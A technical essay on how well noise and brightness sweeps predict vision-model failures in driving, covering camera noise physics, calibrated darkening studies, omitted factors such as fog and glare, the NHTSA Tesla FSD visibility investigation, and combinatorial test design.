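Auto exposure complicates the path for real cameras. It can also lengthen the exposure time, which collects more electrons but risks motion blur. If the sky behind a pedestrian is bright, auto exposure may set a low gain, which leaves the pedestrian dark but almost free of noise, as in the settings with negative b and σ = 0. Its settings can also vary between shots of the same scene, which is why Baek and colleagues took five shots.

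The brightness shift b can also darken shadows more than a real loss of light would. A common tone curve raises each linear value to the power 1/2.2, so halving the light multiplies values in the finished image by 0.73. A pixel at 0.8 drops to 0.58 and one at 0.2 drops to 0.15. A shift of b = −0.2 has nearly the same effect on the bright pixel, which drops to 0.6, but it turns the dark one black, at 0.

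### What the ISP does to the noise

Shot noise is stronger in brighter pixels. In the example camera at a gain of 64, a raw value of 0.1 has σ = 0.032 and a raw value of 0.9 has σ = 0.078. The tone curve then stretches dark values and compresses bright ones, which makes the dark pixel noisier than the bright one in the finished image. The dark pixel ends up with σ of about 0.05 and the bright one with about 0.04, whereas the sweep uses the same σ for both.

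Clipping adds a further error. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) plots the average of clipped noisy values for a Nexus 6P phone at ISO 6400, and near black and white this average differs greatly from the true intensity. In the sweep, noise with σ = 0.08 can likewise only lighten a black pixel, by 0.032 on average, or about eight grey levels. Sensors avoid this in raw data by adding a constant offset to every reading, which preserves noise below the black level, as *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) explains.

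Demosaicing correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels. If the ISP fills in a missing green value by averaging four neighbours, the noise in the new value has half their standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each of them. EMVA lists demosaicing, denoising and sharpening as steps that break its assumption of independent noise, and its linear method does not apply to images processed this way.

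Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, measured how far the noise in finished smartphone photographs departs from the sweep's formula. They used SIDD, a set of paired clean and noisy pictures, and built a noise model with two parts: a filter that spreads random values over neighbouring pixels and colours, and a table that sets the distribution of noise at each brightness. They then removed one part at a time:

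- Without any spread between pixels, the error in spatial correlation rose by 586%. A filter five pixels wide was enough to avoid this, so the correlation is mostly short-range.
- With a normal distribution of the right mean and variance at each brightness, the error in the distribution of noise values more than doubled, because the real noise is skewed and has heavy tails.

The sweep's noise has both of these faults because it is independent and normal, and its σ also doesn't vary with brightness. However, these are errors in the noise statistics, and Song and Rodríguez Muñoz did not test a classifier or detector.

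Correlation between pixels probably matters to a model, because averaging removes less correlated noise than independent noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that a network's first layer can average out independent noise, with the remaining noise energy falling in inverse proportion to the square of the filter's width. For example, averaging a 7 × 7 block of independent noise with σ = 0.07 reduces σ to 0.01. If the noise comes in blotches of 3 × 3 pixels, each with a single value, the block holds only about five independent values and σ falls only to about 0.03. In the paper's experiments, ResNet-50 networks with wider first-layer filters were more accurate under Gaussian noise. *GALOSH* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in denoising software, where correlated, brightness-dependent noise in finished images defeats classical denoisers that assume independent noise.

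On the other hand, the ISP may leave hardly any noise. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) estimates that the noise in its real images, after processing and downsizing, was less than half a grey level (the smallest step between pixel values). The sweep's first step above zero, σ = 0.02, is about five grey levels, more than ten times as much, so σ = 0 was the realistic setting for that camera in that light.

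Some phones reduce noise even in their raw files. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, photographed plain boards and textured scenes with an iPhone 11 Pro, using the same settings for both and turning off every optional processing feature. The raw files of the textured scenes were noisy, but those of the boards were smooth. Bhatt and Kaiser conclude that the image signal processor (ISP) smooths uniform areas in the raw data. The noise on such a phone depends on what is in the picture, so neither a single σ nor a separate σ for each brightness can describe it.

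### Choosing a range from measurements

A tester can replace the rectangle with a range of light levels and use the noise and brightness the camera produces at each one. This takes four steps.

**Measure the sensor.** Photograph an evenly lit surface twice at each of many exposure levels. Subtracting one picture of a pair from the other removes the fixed differences between pixels, and half the variance of the result is the noise variance. EMVA's equation relates it to the mean grey value:

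noise variance = K²r² + 1/12 + K × (mean − mean in the dark)

The 1/12 comes from rounding. On a graph of variance against mean, the points fall on a line with slope K. If the variance is 2.33 in the dark and 502.33 when the mean is 1,000 levels higher, K is 500/1,000, or 0.5. Then r is √((2.33 − 0.083)/0.25), or 3.0 electrons. The tester repeats this at every gain the camera uses.

**Convert light into electrons.** EMVA gives the number of photons per pixel as

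photons = 50.34 × A × t × λ × E

where A is the pixel's area in square micrometres, t the exposure time in milliseconds, λ the wavelength in micrometres, and E the light power at the sensor in microwatts per square centimetre. Take a street lit at 10 lux and a coat that reflects 20% of the light. A lens at f/2 passes on about one sixteenth of what the coat reflects, so 0.125 lux reaches the sensor. If all of it is green light at 0.555 μm, that is 0.0183 μW/cm². A pixel 3 μm wide then receives about 46 photons in 10 milliseconds. With a quantum efficiency of 60% it collects 28 electrons, and with r = 3 the signal-to-noise ratio is about 4.6. White light needs a more careful conversion, but the result shows where on the scale the camera is working.

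The camera's logs record the exposure times and gains it actually uses, and the ODD specifies the range of light levels. A buyer can use a light meter to check a claim such as "from 10 to 10,000 lux, with this camera's auto exposure."

**Alter the raw data.** Start from a well-lit raw image and multiply its electron counts by k, the fraction of light to keep. The noise is now too small, so add noise with variance

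k(1 − k)μ + (1 − k²)r²

When an image with a mean signal of μ = 10,000 electrons and read noise of r = 3 electrons is scaled by k = 0.01, its noise variance falls to about 1. Adding noise with a variance of about 108 brings the total to 109, which is what a camera would record at a mean signal of 100 electrons. *Rawgment* (2022) uses the same principle to account for noise already in the source image. The method works only for darkening, because the added noise would need a negative variance if k were above 1.

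A normal distribution approximates the Poisson poorly when there are few electrons. At a mean of two electrons, it gives an 8% probability to negative counts, which are impossible. *ELVIS* (2025) also notes that approximating shot and read noise together with one normal distribution is good enough in bright light but inaccurate in low light. Drawing the counts from a Poisson distribution, or randomly discarding a share 1 − k of the electrons, avoids the problem.

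A realistic simulation runs the camera's own image signal processor (ISP) with the settings it would use at the new gain, including denoising strength. If only finished images exist, the tester has to undo the ISP first. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) describes a method that reverses the steps of a simulated ISP, adds Poisson–Gaussian noise to the recovered raw values and runs the steps forwards again. The resulting noise varies with brightness as it should, but reversing an ISP can't recover highlights that it has clipped.

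### How accurate calibrated noise is

Many raw files contain a noise profile from the camera maker, which would save the tester from measuring the noise. But Bhatt and Kaiser found that the profiles for two iPhones level off at high ISO, which is physically impossible because higher gain must amplify the noise. They built their own profiles for four cameras. They used textured scenes to correct for the smoothing on the iPhones, and replaced the read noise term with real pictures taken in complete darkness.

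The profiles were judged by running the same denoising network on real and synthetic noise and comparing how well it recovered the clean image. The scores are in decibels, where a 10 dB difference means a tenfold difference in squared error.

| Camera | Gap to real noise, maker's or Adobe's profile | Gap to real noise, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, main | 5.33 dB | 1.89 dB |
| iPhone 11 Pro, telephoto | 3.73 dB | 1.73 dB |
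| Sony RX100 IV | 0.36 dB | 0.29 dB |
| Sony A7R III | 1.36 dB | 1.31 dB |

Calibration removed more than half of the gap for the iPhones. For the Sonys, the existing profiles were already about as good as the calibrated ones. But the network still did better on synthetic noise than on real noise for every camera. On the iPhone's main camera, its squared error was about 1.5 times as large on real noise as on calibrated noise. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because a real noisy picture and its clean counterpart are separate shots, and any movement between them counts as error. Even so, calibrated noise is probably a little too easy as a test.

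Using one noise level for the whole sensor may also be too simple. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) measures noise separately for each pixel and argues that a single variance misses differences that matter in low light.

For cameras with no raw output, testers can use a second version of the EMVA standard, which treats the camera as a black box and requires neither raw data nor a linear response. It measures the noise in the camera's final images but doesn't recover the raw values, so the tester has to imitate that noise directly, as Song and Rodríguez Muñoz do, or photograph the scenes in dim light.

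Simulators can include the camera as well as the scene. *VALERIE22* (2023), a set of rendered street scenes, adds Gaussian noise before automatic exposure and the tone curve. When the exposure control brightens a dark scene, it also amplifies the noise, which reproduces part of the link between light and noise. The camera model leaves out shot noise, and its developers chose the settings to resemble Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. *Neural Network Generalization* (2019) goes further and simulates a particular automotive sensor from its specifications. Several earlier studies reported that results from the simulation software it uses closely match measured sensors.

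### Detection in simulated and real low light

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, tested whether calibrated darkening predicts a detector's performance on real dark images. They used raw street photographs from a Sony camera and a detector trained on raw images. In each of three runs, they paired each of 500 people photographed in normal light with a person of similar size photographed in low light. They darkened the normal-light image until the average electron count over the person matched that in the low-light image, and matched the gain as well. For comparison, they also darkened the images by scaling them without adjusting the noise.

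The table gives average precision for detecting people. The first column of scores averages it over ten thresholds for how well the predicted box must overlap the true one, and the second uses a threshold of 0.75. The margins are one standard deviation over the three runs.

| Images | Average over thresholds | Overlap of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Real low light | 0.30 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| Calibrated darkening, matched gain | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.29 ± 0.02 |
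| Plain darkening, matched gain | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
| Plain darkening, original gain | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

Calibrated darkening came within 0.01 of the real result, while plain darkening was 0.03 too high. This suggests that calibration helps, but three runs are too few to be sure of differences this small. At the stricter threshold, even calibrated darkening was 0.05 too high. Pais and colleagues suggest that people may have drawn the true boxes less accurately in dark photographs, which would lower the real score. Plain darkening at the original gain came closest at that threshold, presumably because the effects of its missing noise and excessive darkness happened to cancel out.

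In a second experiment, Pais and colleagues separated noise from brightness. They darkened images of the same 500 well-lit people to a series of light levels, once with the original gain and once with the gain raised to restore the image's brightness.

| Average electrons per pixel | Original gain | Raised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
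| 8 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Both columns start from the same number of electrons, so apart from rounding they have the same signal-to-noise ratio. At 14 electrons, noise lowers this detector's score by about 0.03, and leaving the picture dark lowers it by another 0.16. Its performance in dim light therefore depends mostly on whether the camera raises the gain. On the real photographs, where the camera had set its own exposure, scores stayed between 0.28 and 0.35 in all ten bands of light. The darkest band covered 3 to 34 electrons, which is too wide a range to show whether scores collapse at the lowest counts.

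These results don't directly apply to a sweep on finished images. The detector works on raw data, so the experiment doesn't test an ISP's denoising or tone curve, and none of the simulated sets used Gaussian noise of a fixed σ. The experiment also covers only one camera and one detector. Four of the six authors work at Dotphoton, which co-funded the lead author's doctorate. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) has a wider benchmark that includes raw-data versions of lighting changes and sensor noise for object detection and segmentation, but its dark images are also synthetic.

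### The sweep as a stress test

Defenders of simple sweeps can answer that they never meant to imitate a camera, just as an engineer who shakes a circuit board on a test bench doesn't claim that the vibration matches any particular road. A sweep takes almost no effort to run, anyone can repeat it exactly, and it can show a developer that a new version of a model has started failing at σ = 0.02 and needs investigation. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), which tests models that combine images and text, takes this position when it describes its photometric and occlusion tests as controlled corruptions and not as a full simulation of real conditions.

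This is a fair defence of the sweep as a development tool, but a pass at high σ is still not a safety margin for real noise, because correlated noise at a lower σ could do more damage. Pais and colleagues found that plain darkening was too easy a test with one gain setting and too hard with the other, so a simplified simulation can err in either direction.

A stress test also needs a clear scale. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* adds noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.1 to 3.0, says this applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, and describes σ = 1 as clearly visible grain. On that scale, σ = 1 would turn about 62% of mid-grey values fully black or fully white. On the 0 to 255 scale, which the paper uses for clipping, σ = 1 would be invisible. The two scales differ by a factor of 255, so a reader can't tell how severe the test was.

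### A comparison for one camera

A tester can find out directly whether either kind of simulation works for a given camera and model. With the camera on a tripod, photograph a still scene in good light and then twice at each dim level of interest, using the auto exposure the camera will have in service. Save both the raw and the finished files. From the well-lit picture, make two simulated versions of each dim one:

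- the finished image, altered with the sweep's formula, with σ and b chosen to match the noise and brightness of dim pictures of other scenes
- the raw image, darkened with calibrated noise and run through the camera's ISP

The tester then runs the model on all the pictures and compares its results scene by scene. The two real dim pictures differ only in their noise and perhaps their exposure settings, so even with a perfect simulation, we can expect the model's answer to change between a simulated and a real picture as often as it does between the two real ones. Bhatt and Kaiser used pairs of real noisy shots as a baseline in the same way.

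If the model's answers on real and simulated images disagree as often as in the earlier example of 400 pairs, measuring the accuracy gap to within 2 points takes about 860 scenes at each light level. The tester should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable. If the whole confidence interval for the calibrated version falls inside that limit and the sweep's interval falls outside it, only the calibrated images can replace further dim photographs at those light levels. The result holds for that model, camera and ISP version. Bhatt and Kaiser caution that a software update may change how a phone processes images, so the tester would have to repeat at least part of the comparison after an update.

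## Sensor and scene factors that the sweep leaves out

A detector that passed the sweep could still miss a pedestrian because mud covers part of the lens or the sun is low behind her, even if the simulated noise and brightness matched a real camera perfectly. Critics of the sweep argue that factors like these cause more failures than noise and brightness do. Only some of these factors resemble changes the sweep already makes.

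The examples use a camera for which an object's size in pixels is 1,000 times its real size divided by its distance. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide is 34 pixels tall and 10 pixels wide at 50 metres.

### The camera and lens

**Motion blur.** While the shutter is open, a turning camera smears the scene by 1,000 × ω × t pixels, where ω is the turning speed in radians per second and t is the exposure time in seconds. If a car turns at 20° (0.35 radians) a second, a 20-millisecond exposure smears the scene by seven pixels, most of the pedestrian's width, and a 5-millisecond exposure smears it by less than two. In a camera, the blur occurs before the sensor adds noise, so software that blurs an already noisy file removes noise that a camera would have kept.

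**Defocus.** An unfocused lens spreads each point of the scene over a small disc, which removes fine detail but hardly changes the average brightness. Heat can shift a lens enough to put it out of focus.

**Lens flare.** Light from the sun or a headlamp reflects and scatters inside the lens, adding bright spots and a haze of stray light to the image. Suppose a wall produces 1,000 electrons per pixel and a coat in front of it produces 900, with read noise of 3 electrons. The difference is 100 and its noise is √(1,009 + 909) = 44, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.3. If stray light adds 8,000 electrons to both, the difference is still 100 but the noise rises to 134, and the ratio falls to 0.75. A positive b in the sweep also brightens both pixels equally, but it adds no noise.

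**Dirt and water.** A spot of mud 35 pixels across can hide the pedestrian completely. It stays in the same place from image to image, so the detector may miss her many times in a row. A water droplet acts as a small lens and distorts whatever is behind it.

Most camera sensors have a rolling shutter, which means they read their rows one after another. If a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows, a three-metre-tall bus crossing 10 metres away at 15 metres per second moves nine pixels while the sensor reads the rows it occupies, so its upright edges lean in the image. LED lights can also cause errors because many of them flicker. If a traffic light pulses 100 times a second and is lit for a quarter of each cycle, a one-millisecond exposure falls entirely in the dark part 65% of the time, and the light appears to be off. Cameras use exposures that short mainly in strong sunlight, when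 the images have little noise.

**Hot pixels and ageing.** A hot pixel reads too high in every image, and demosaicing spreads the error into a small coloured blotch. Hot pixels become more common as a sensor ages or warms up. The sweep draws fresh noise for each image, so it doesn't test a model against a defect that stays in the same place. Lenses also scratch and become cloudy with age.

**Miscalibration.** A model can label an object correctly and still get its distance wrong. On a flat road, a camera 1.5 metres above the ground can estimate distance as

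distance = 1.5 × 1,000 / y

where y is how many pixels below the horizon the object meets the road. At 50 metres, y is 30. If the camera tilts by 0.2° after a knock, y changes by 3.5 pixels and the estimate becomes 45 or 57 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

The sweep leaves out **dropped frames**. At 20 metres per second and 30 images a second, a car travels 6.7 metres while its camera drops ten images in a row. Accuracy per image doesn't reflect this gap, because every image that arrives may be perfect.

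### Light

The sweep's brightness parameter b changes the whole image by the same amount, but real light has a direction, so its effect varies across the scene. A low sun behind a pedestrian turns her into a silhouette. The same sun behind the camera lights her well but casts long shadows, whose edges can be sharper than the outline of a dark coat. A solver can cover smooth shading across an image with a few extra inputs, but these don't cover shadow edges, where brightness changes abruptly.

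The sweep also leaves out changes in the colour of the light. Low-pressure sodium street lamps give almost pure yellow light, so a red coat and a green hedge differ only in brightness. Adding the brightness offset b to every channel preserves the difference between red and green unless clipping removes it.

Some scenes contain more contrast than a camera can record in one exposure. The example camera from the previous section, which reaches white at 10,000 electrons and has read noise of 3 electrons, covers a range of about 3,300 to 1. At a tunnel exit, sunlight outside might be 1,000 times as strong as the light inside, and the surfaces might reflect anywhere from 5% to 80% of it, a range of 16,000 to 1. The image will then show either the road outside as white or the tunnel wall as black. The camera also needs time to adjust when it leaves the tunnel. If auto exposure takes half a second,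 a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres with badly exposed images. A sweep doesn't test this transition because it uses steady settings.

### The scene

Fog comes closest to a brightness change, but its effect depends on distance. In the usual model, a pixel with true value x, showing something at distance d, becomes

x′ = x·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

Here A is the brightness of the fog and β is its density, which is roughly 3 divided by the visibility in metres. When visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian's contrast falls to 55% of its clear-air value at 20 metres and 22% at 50 metres. No single value of b can reproduce this, because b is the same for near and far objects and leaves contrast unchanged.

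Dust has a similar effect but is often patchy, and a vehicle ahead can raise a cloud within a second. Rain adds streaks, reflections on the road and drops on the lens.

Noise also impairs detection more at greater distances. At 100 metres the pedestrian covers a quarter as many pixels as at 50, and averaging over a quarter of the pixels gives half the signal-to-noise ratio. A detector that works at σ = 0.04 at 50 metres may therefore fail at 100.

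Occlusion hides part of the object. A busy background can add edges that compete with the object's own, as when a fire engine stands behind a red stop sign. Unfamiliar objects are the hardest to include in a sweep because unfamiliarity has no numerical scale. A tester can raise fog from 0% to 100%, but there is no similar range of settings between an ordinary trailer and one lying on its side.

### Lidar and radar

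Many vehicles also carry lidar or radar, whose errors are unlike image noise. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. Darkness hardly affects it, but fog weakens the pulse in both directions, leaving a share of e^(−2βd), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the object. With 100 metres of visibility, 5% of the light remains for an object 50 metres away. Droplets also reflect the pulse, creating false points near the car, while a black or wet surface may return too little light to detect. Vassilev and colleagues mention that lidar may struggle to detect objects in heavy rain. Adding Gaussian noise to each measured distance imitates small timing errors but doesn't produce missing or false points.

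Radar waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does, but radar gives a coarser picture. A 77-gigahertz antenna 10 centimetres wide has a beam about 2.2° wide, which is nearly two metres across at 50 metres. Pedestrians reflect much less than cars, and signals that bounce off a guard rail can cause false detections.

Combining sensors adds the risk that they are misaligned, which testing each sensor separately could miss. If the camera and lidar are misaligned by half a degree, the lidar's points land 44 centimetres to one side of a pedestrian at 50 metres, which is almost the pedestrian's full width.

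### Comparing the losses

ImageNet-C applies several of the omitted factors, along with noise and brightness, to the same photographs. The table gives ResNet-50's approximate error rate under ten of the 15 corruptions, averaged over the five severities and calculated the same way as the two figures in the first section. The error rate on clean images is 24%.

| Corruption | Average error |
|---|---|
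| Shot noise | 73% |
| Gaussian noise | 71% |
| Snow | 68% |
| Frost | 62% |
| Defocus blur | 61% |
| Motion blur | 61% |
| Lower contrast | 61% |
| Fog | 54% |
| JPEG compression | 47% |
| Brightness | 32% |

Brightness does the least damage of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. It lowers accuracy by 8 points, compared with 30 for fog and 37 for motion blur, so a sweep over brightness alone would miss much larger losses. This supports the critics, although ImageNet-C only brightens images, so it doesn't directly test darkness.

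The 47-point loss from Gaussian noise supports the sweep less than it seems to, because the benchmark's noise starts at σ = 0.08, where the 35-setting sweep ends, and rises to 0.38. The loss within the sweep's range must be smaller, and could well be below the loss from motion blur. The ranking also depends on how Hendrycks and Dietterich set the severities, since nothing makes severity 3 fog equivalent to severity 3 noise.

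A fairer comparison would be based on how many errors each factor causes in service. Suppose glare occurs in 2% of driving and adds 40 points to the error rate, while noise occurs in 30% and adds 1 point. Glare then adds 0.8 points to the overall error rate, and noise adds 0.3. A rare, severe factor can therefore cause more errors than a common, mild one, but the calculation requires knowing how often each factor occurs in the operational design domain (ODD).

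### Certifying camera movement

ImageNet-C does not test camera position. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much camera position matters and certified a range of positions. They placed 20 common indoor objects, one at a time, on a table in a simulated room and tested classifiers on six views of each, 120 in all.

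A ResNet-50 trained with random sideways camera movements labelled 88.3% of the original views correctly. When Hu and colleagues tested 100 sideways shifts of up to five centimetres for each view, the model labelled only 63.3% of views correctly at every shift.

Their remedy is the smoothing method that Li and colleagues used for brightness. Two camera movements in a row amount to a single movement, so the same proof applies, with positions in place of brightness shifts. The smoothed classifier votes over 1,000 random camera positions. For several movements at once, including rotation about a fixed axis, the vote cannot change while

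√[(θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)²] < ½·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where θ is the rotation, the three t values are shifts in metres, and each σ is the spread of the random movements of that kind. With σ_z = 0.1 metres and all the wrong votes on one label, certifying 10 centimetres towards or away from the object requires a vote of just over 84%.

Over that range, the smoothed ResNet-18 had a certified accuracy of 81.7%, at 99% confidence for each view. Trying 100 positions within the range also gave 81.7%, so the search matched the proof, as it nearly did for brightness. But the test set has only 120 views. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 74% to 88%, and six views of one object are probably not independent.

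The method also requires images from all those random positions. Hu and colleagues computed them from a dense three-dimensional scan of the room, and a car on a public road would not normally have a comparable scan of its surroundings. The computed images are all sharp, so the certificate covers a misplaced camera but not blur from camera movement during the exposure.

### The Tesla visibility investigation

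Crash investigations provide a different kind of evidence about which omitted factors matter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver assistance system that the driver must supervise. Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, when it introduced software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

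NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, reports that this followed four incidents, including a crash in which a Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which a Reuters report in Malay Mail describes as a required step before it can seek a recall.

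NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine incidents. The document that opened the second stage has the same title and gives the number of vehicles as 3,203,754. NHTSA names six more incidents to examine there and says that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

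On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter lists glare, fog and airborne dust as conditions of concern. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or dust. A table of noise and brightness results would not provide any of this information. NHTSA also asks whether Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is accurate.

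Several of the requests concern what Tesla calls direct photon counting, which the company said in April 2025 had eliminated the glare problem. If this means using raw sensor values, it could keep contrast that the image signal processor would compress. It could not recover detail from pixels that have already reached their maximum value, or remove the noise that stray light adds.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation in the present tense.

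The investigation shows that glare, fog and dust matter on real roads, but not that Tesla ran a noise and brightness sweep or that any sweep failed to predict a crash. NHTSA has not concluded that the vehicles have a defect. Calculating a failure rate from the nine incidents would require the distance driven in each condition, which is missing.

The incidents also do not show that ordinary darkness is harmless. In its letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. The definition therefore excludes many of the dim scenes that a sweep is meant to represent.

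### Weather and occlusion together

Crashes often involve several of these factors at once. Vassilev and colleagues simulated approaches to a stop sign, varying cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles across three levels each and occlusion across four. They ran all 3⁵ × 4 = 972 combinations and plotted how much the prediction scores varied for two weather parameters at a time. The scores varied most when dense fog coincided with a sun below the horizon. They used these findings to design a second, more severe set of 1,056 scenarios.

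The table lists seven of the scenarios that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail. Confidence is the average over five detectors. It has to reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign, which is the car's stopping distance on a dry road.

| Scene | Confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance partly hides the sign, clear weather | about 0 | 13.6 m |
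| Same ambulance, rain at night | about 0 | 12.6 m |
| Same ambulance, rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Sign with altered colour and texture, clear weather | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Same altered sign, sun ahead | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Same altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

With the ambulance in the way, the detectors were already far too late in clear weather, and bad weather delayed them by only another metre or two. The obstruction, which the sweep leaves out, therefore caused nearly all of the delay in that scene. Fog cut confidence in the altered sign at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02. Having the sun ahead made no difference to the sign, but this is weak evidence about glare because the simulator's setting put the sun 10° below the horizon, which the paper elsewhere treats as night. Vassilev and colleagues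 chose these scenarios to illustrate failures, so the scenarios are not typical of the whole set.

In two drives with a real car, a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 25 miles per hour, confidence was still about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. All five detectors missed the sign, so a warning system that relied on disagreement between them would not have triggered. At 10 miles per hour, confidence reached 0.85, dropped to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, and then recovered. A test using a single image from 12 metres would have counted as a success and missed this drop.

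### When two mild factors cause a failure

Two factors interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If a₀ is the accuracy under normal conditions, a₁ and a₂ the accuracy with each factor alone, and a₁₂ the accuracy with both, the interaction is

a₁₂ − a₁ − a₂ + a₀

Suppose a detector can find a pedestrian either by her outline or by the colour of her coat. It scores 95% under normal conditions, 93% with motion blur, which weakens the outline, and 92% under yellow street lamps, which remove the colour. With both blur and yellow light, it scores 60%. If the two losses added up, it would score 90%, so the interaction is −30 points. A tester who varied one factor at a time would report that neither lowers the score by more than three points.

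Factors also occur together for physical reasons. Dim light leads to longer exposures and therefore more blur, and rain brings wet roads, drops on the lens and headlamp reflections.

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten factors at five levels each give

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations

Testing every combination on 2,000 photographs would take 19.5 billion model runs, or more than seven months at 1,000 images a second. Changing one factor at a time requires only 41 settings, one normal and 40 with a single change, but it misses failures that occur only when several factors change together. Vassilev and colleagues say the growing number of combinations kept them from testing more factors or finer steps. For future work, they suggest random sampling or a search that starts from the scenarios where performance was most sensitive.

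### Pairwise tests

Software testers often use pairwise coverage, in which every pair of levels from any two factors occurs in at least one test. With three factors that are each either present or absent, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Blur | Glare | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, but no test combines blur, glare and rain, so the tester would miss a failure that needs all three.

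Ten factors at five levels each have 9.8 million possible combinations. A standard design with only 50 settings includes each of the 1,125 pairs of levels from two different factors (25 for each of the 45 pairs of factors) exactly twice. If the model always fails with a particular pair of levels, it will therefore fail in at least two of the settings. But the 50 settings can include at most 6,000 of the 15,000 combinations of levels from three factors.

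When a setting in a pairwise test scores low, the tester has to repeat it with fewer changes to find which pair is responsible, because all ten factors may differ from normal. Even if every setting passes, the result covers only the chosen levels, and the test may miss some pairs that cause occasional failures. The plain average over the 50 settings does not estimate accuracy in service, because the design gives heavy fog as much weight as clear air.

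### Random sampling and adaptive search

A tester who wants only an average can still draw one random setting per photograph when a setting has ten factors instead of two. With 2,000 photographs, the margin of error stays near 1.1 points, but more factors make the ODD harder to describe and the images harder to produce.

Random draws are more likely to include common failures than rare ones. If each factor takes its five levels equally often, a particular combination of levels for three factors occurs on average once in 125 draws, and the tester needs 373 draws for a 95% chance of including it. For a combination that occurs once in 10,000 draws, the tester needs about 30,000 draws for the same chance.

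Adaptive search tries to find such failures sooner by using earlier results to choose the next setting:

1. Test some random or pairwise settings.
2. Fit a simple statistical model that predicts the detector's margin from the ten factors.
3. Test the setting where the predicted margin is lowest, or where the prediction is most uncertain.
4. Add the result, fit the model again and repeat.

If the search finds a failure and the simulated image is realistic, the detector does not work at every setting in the range. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that it does, because the search may have started far from a small region where the detector fails. The search works best when the margin falls gradually as conditions get worse. If an object is unfamiliar to the detector, the margin at nearby settings may not indicate a failure.

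The share of searched settings that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate in driving. If 300 of 1,000 searched settings fail, the failures may come from conditions that make up only 0.1% of driving. The tester can correct for this by multiplying each result by the setting's probability in the ODD and dividing by the probability that the search would choose it. This works only if the search records its selection probabilities and could choose any setting that occurs in the ODD. A search that always picks the setting predicted to be worst doesn't meet that condition, so the tester would have to draw new random settings to estimate the failure rate.
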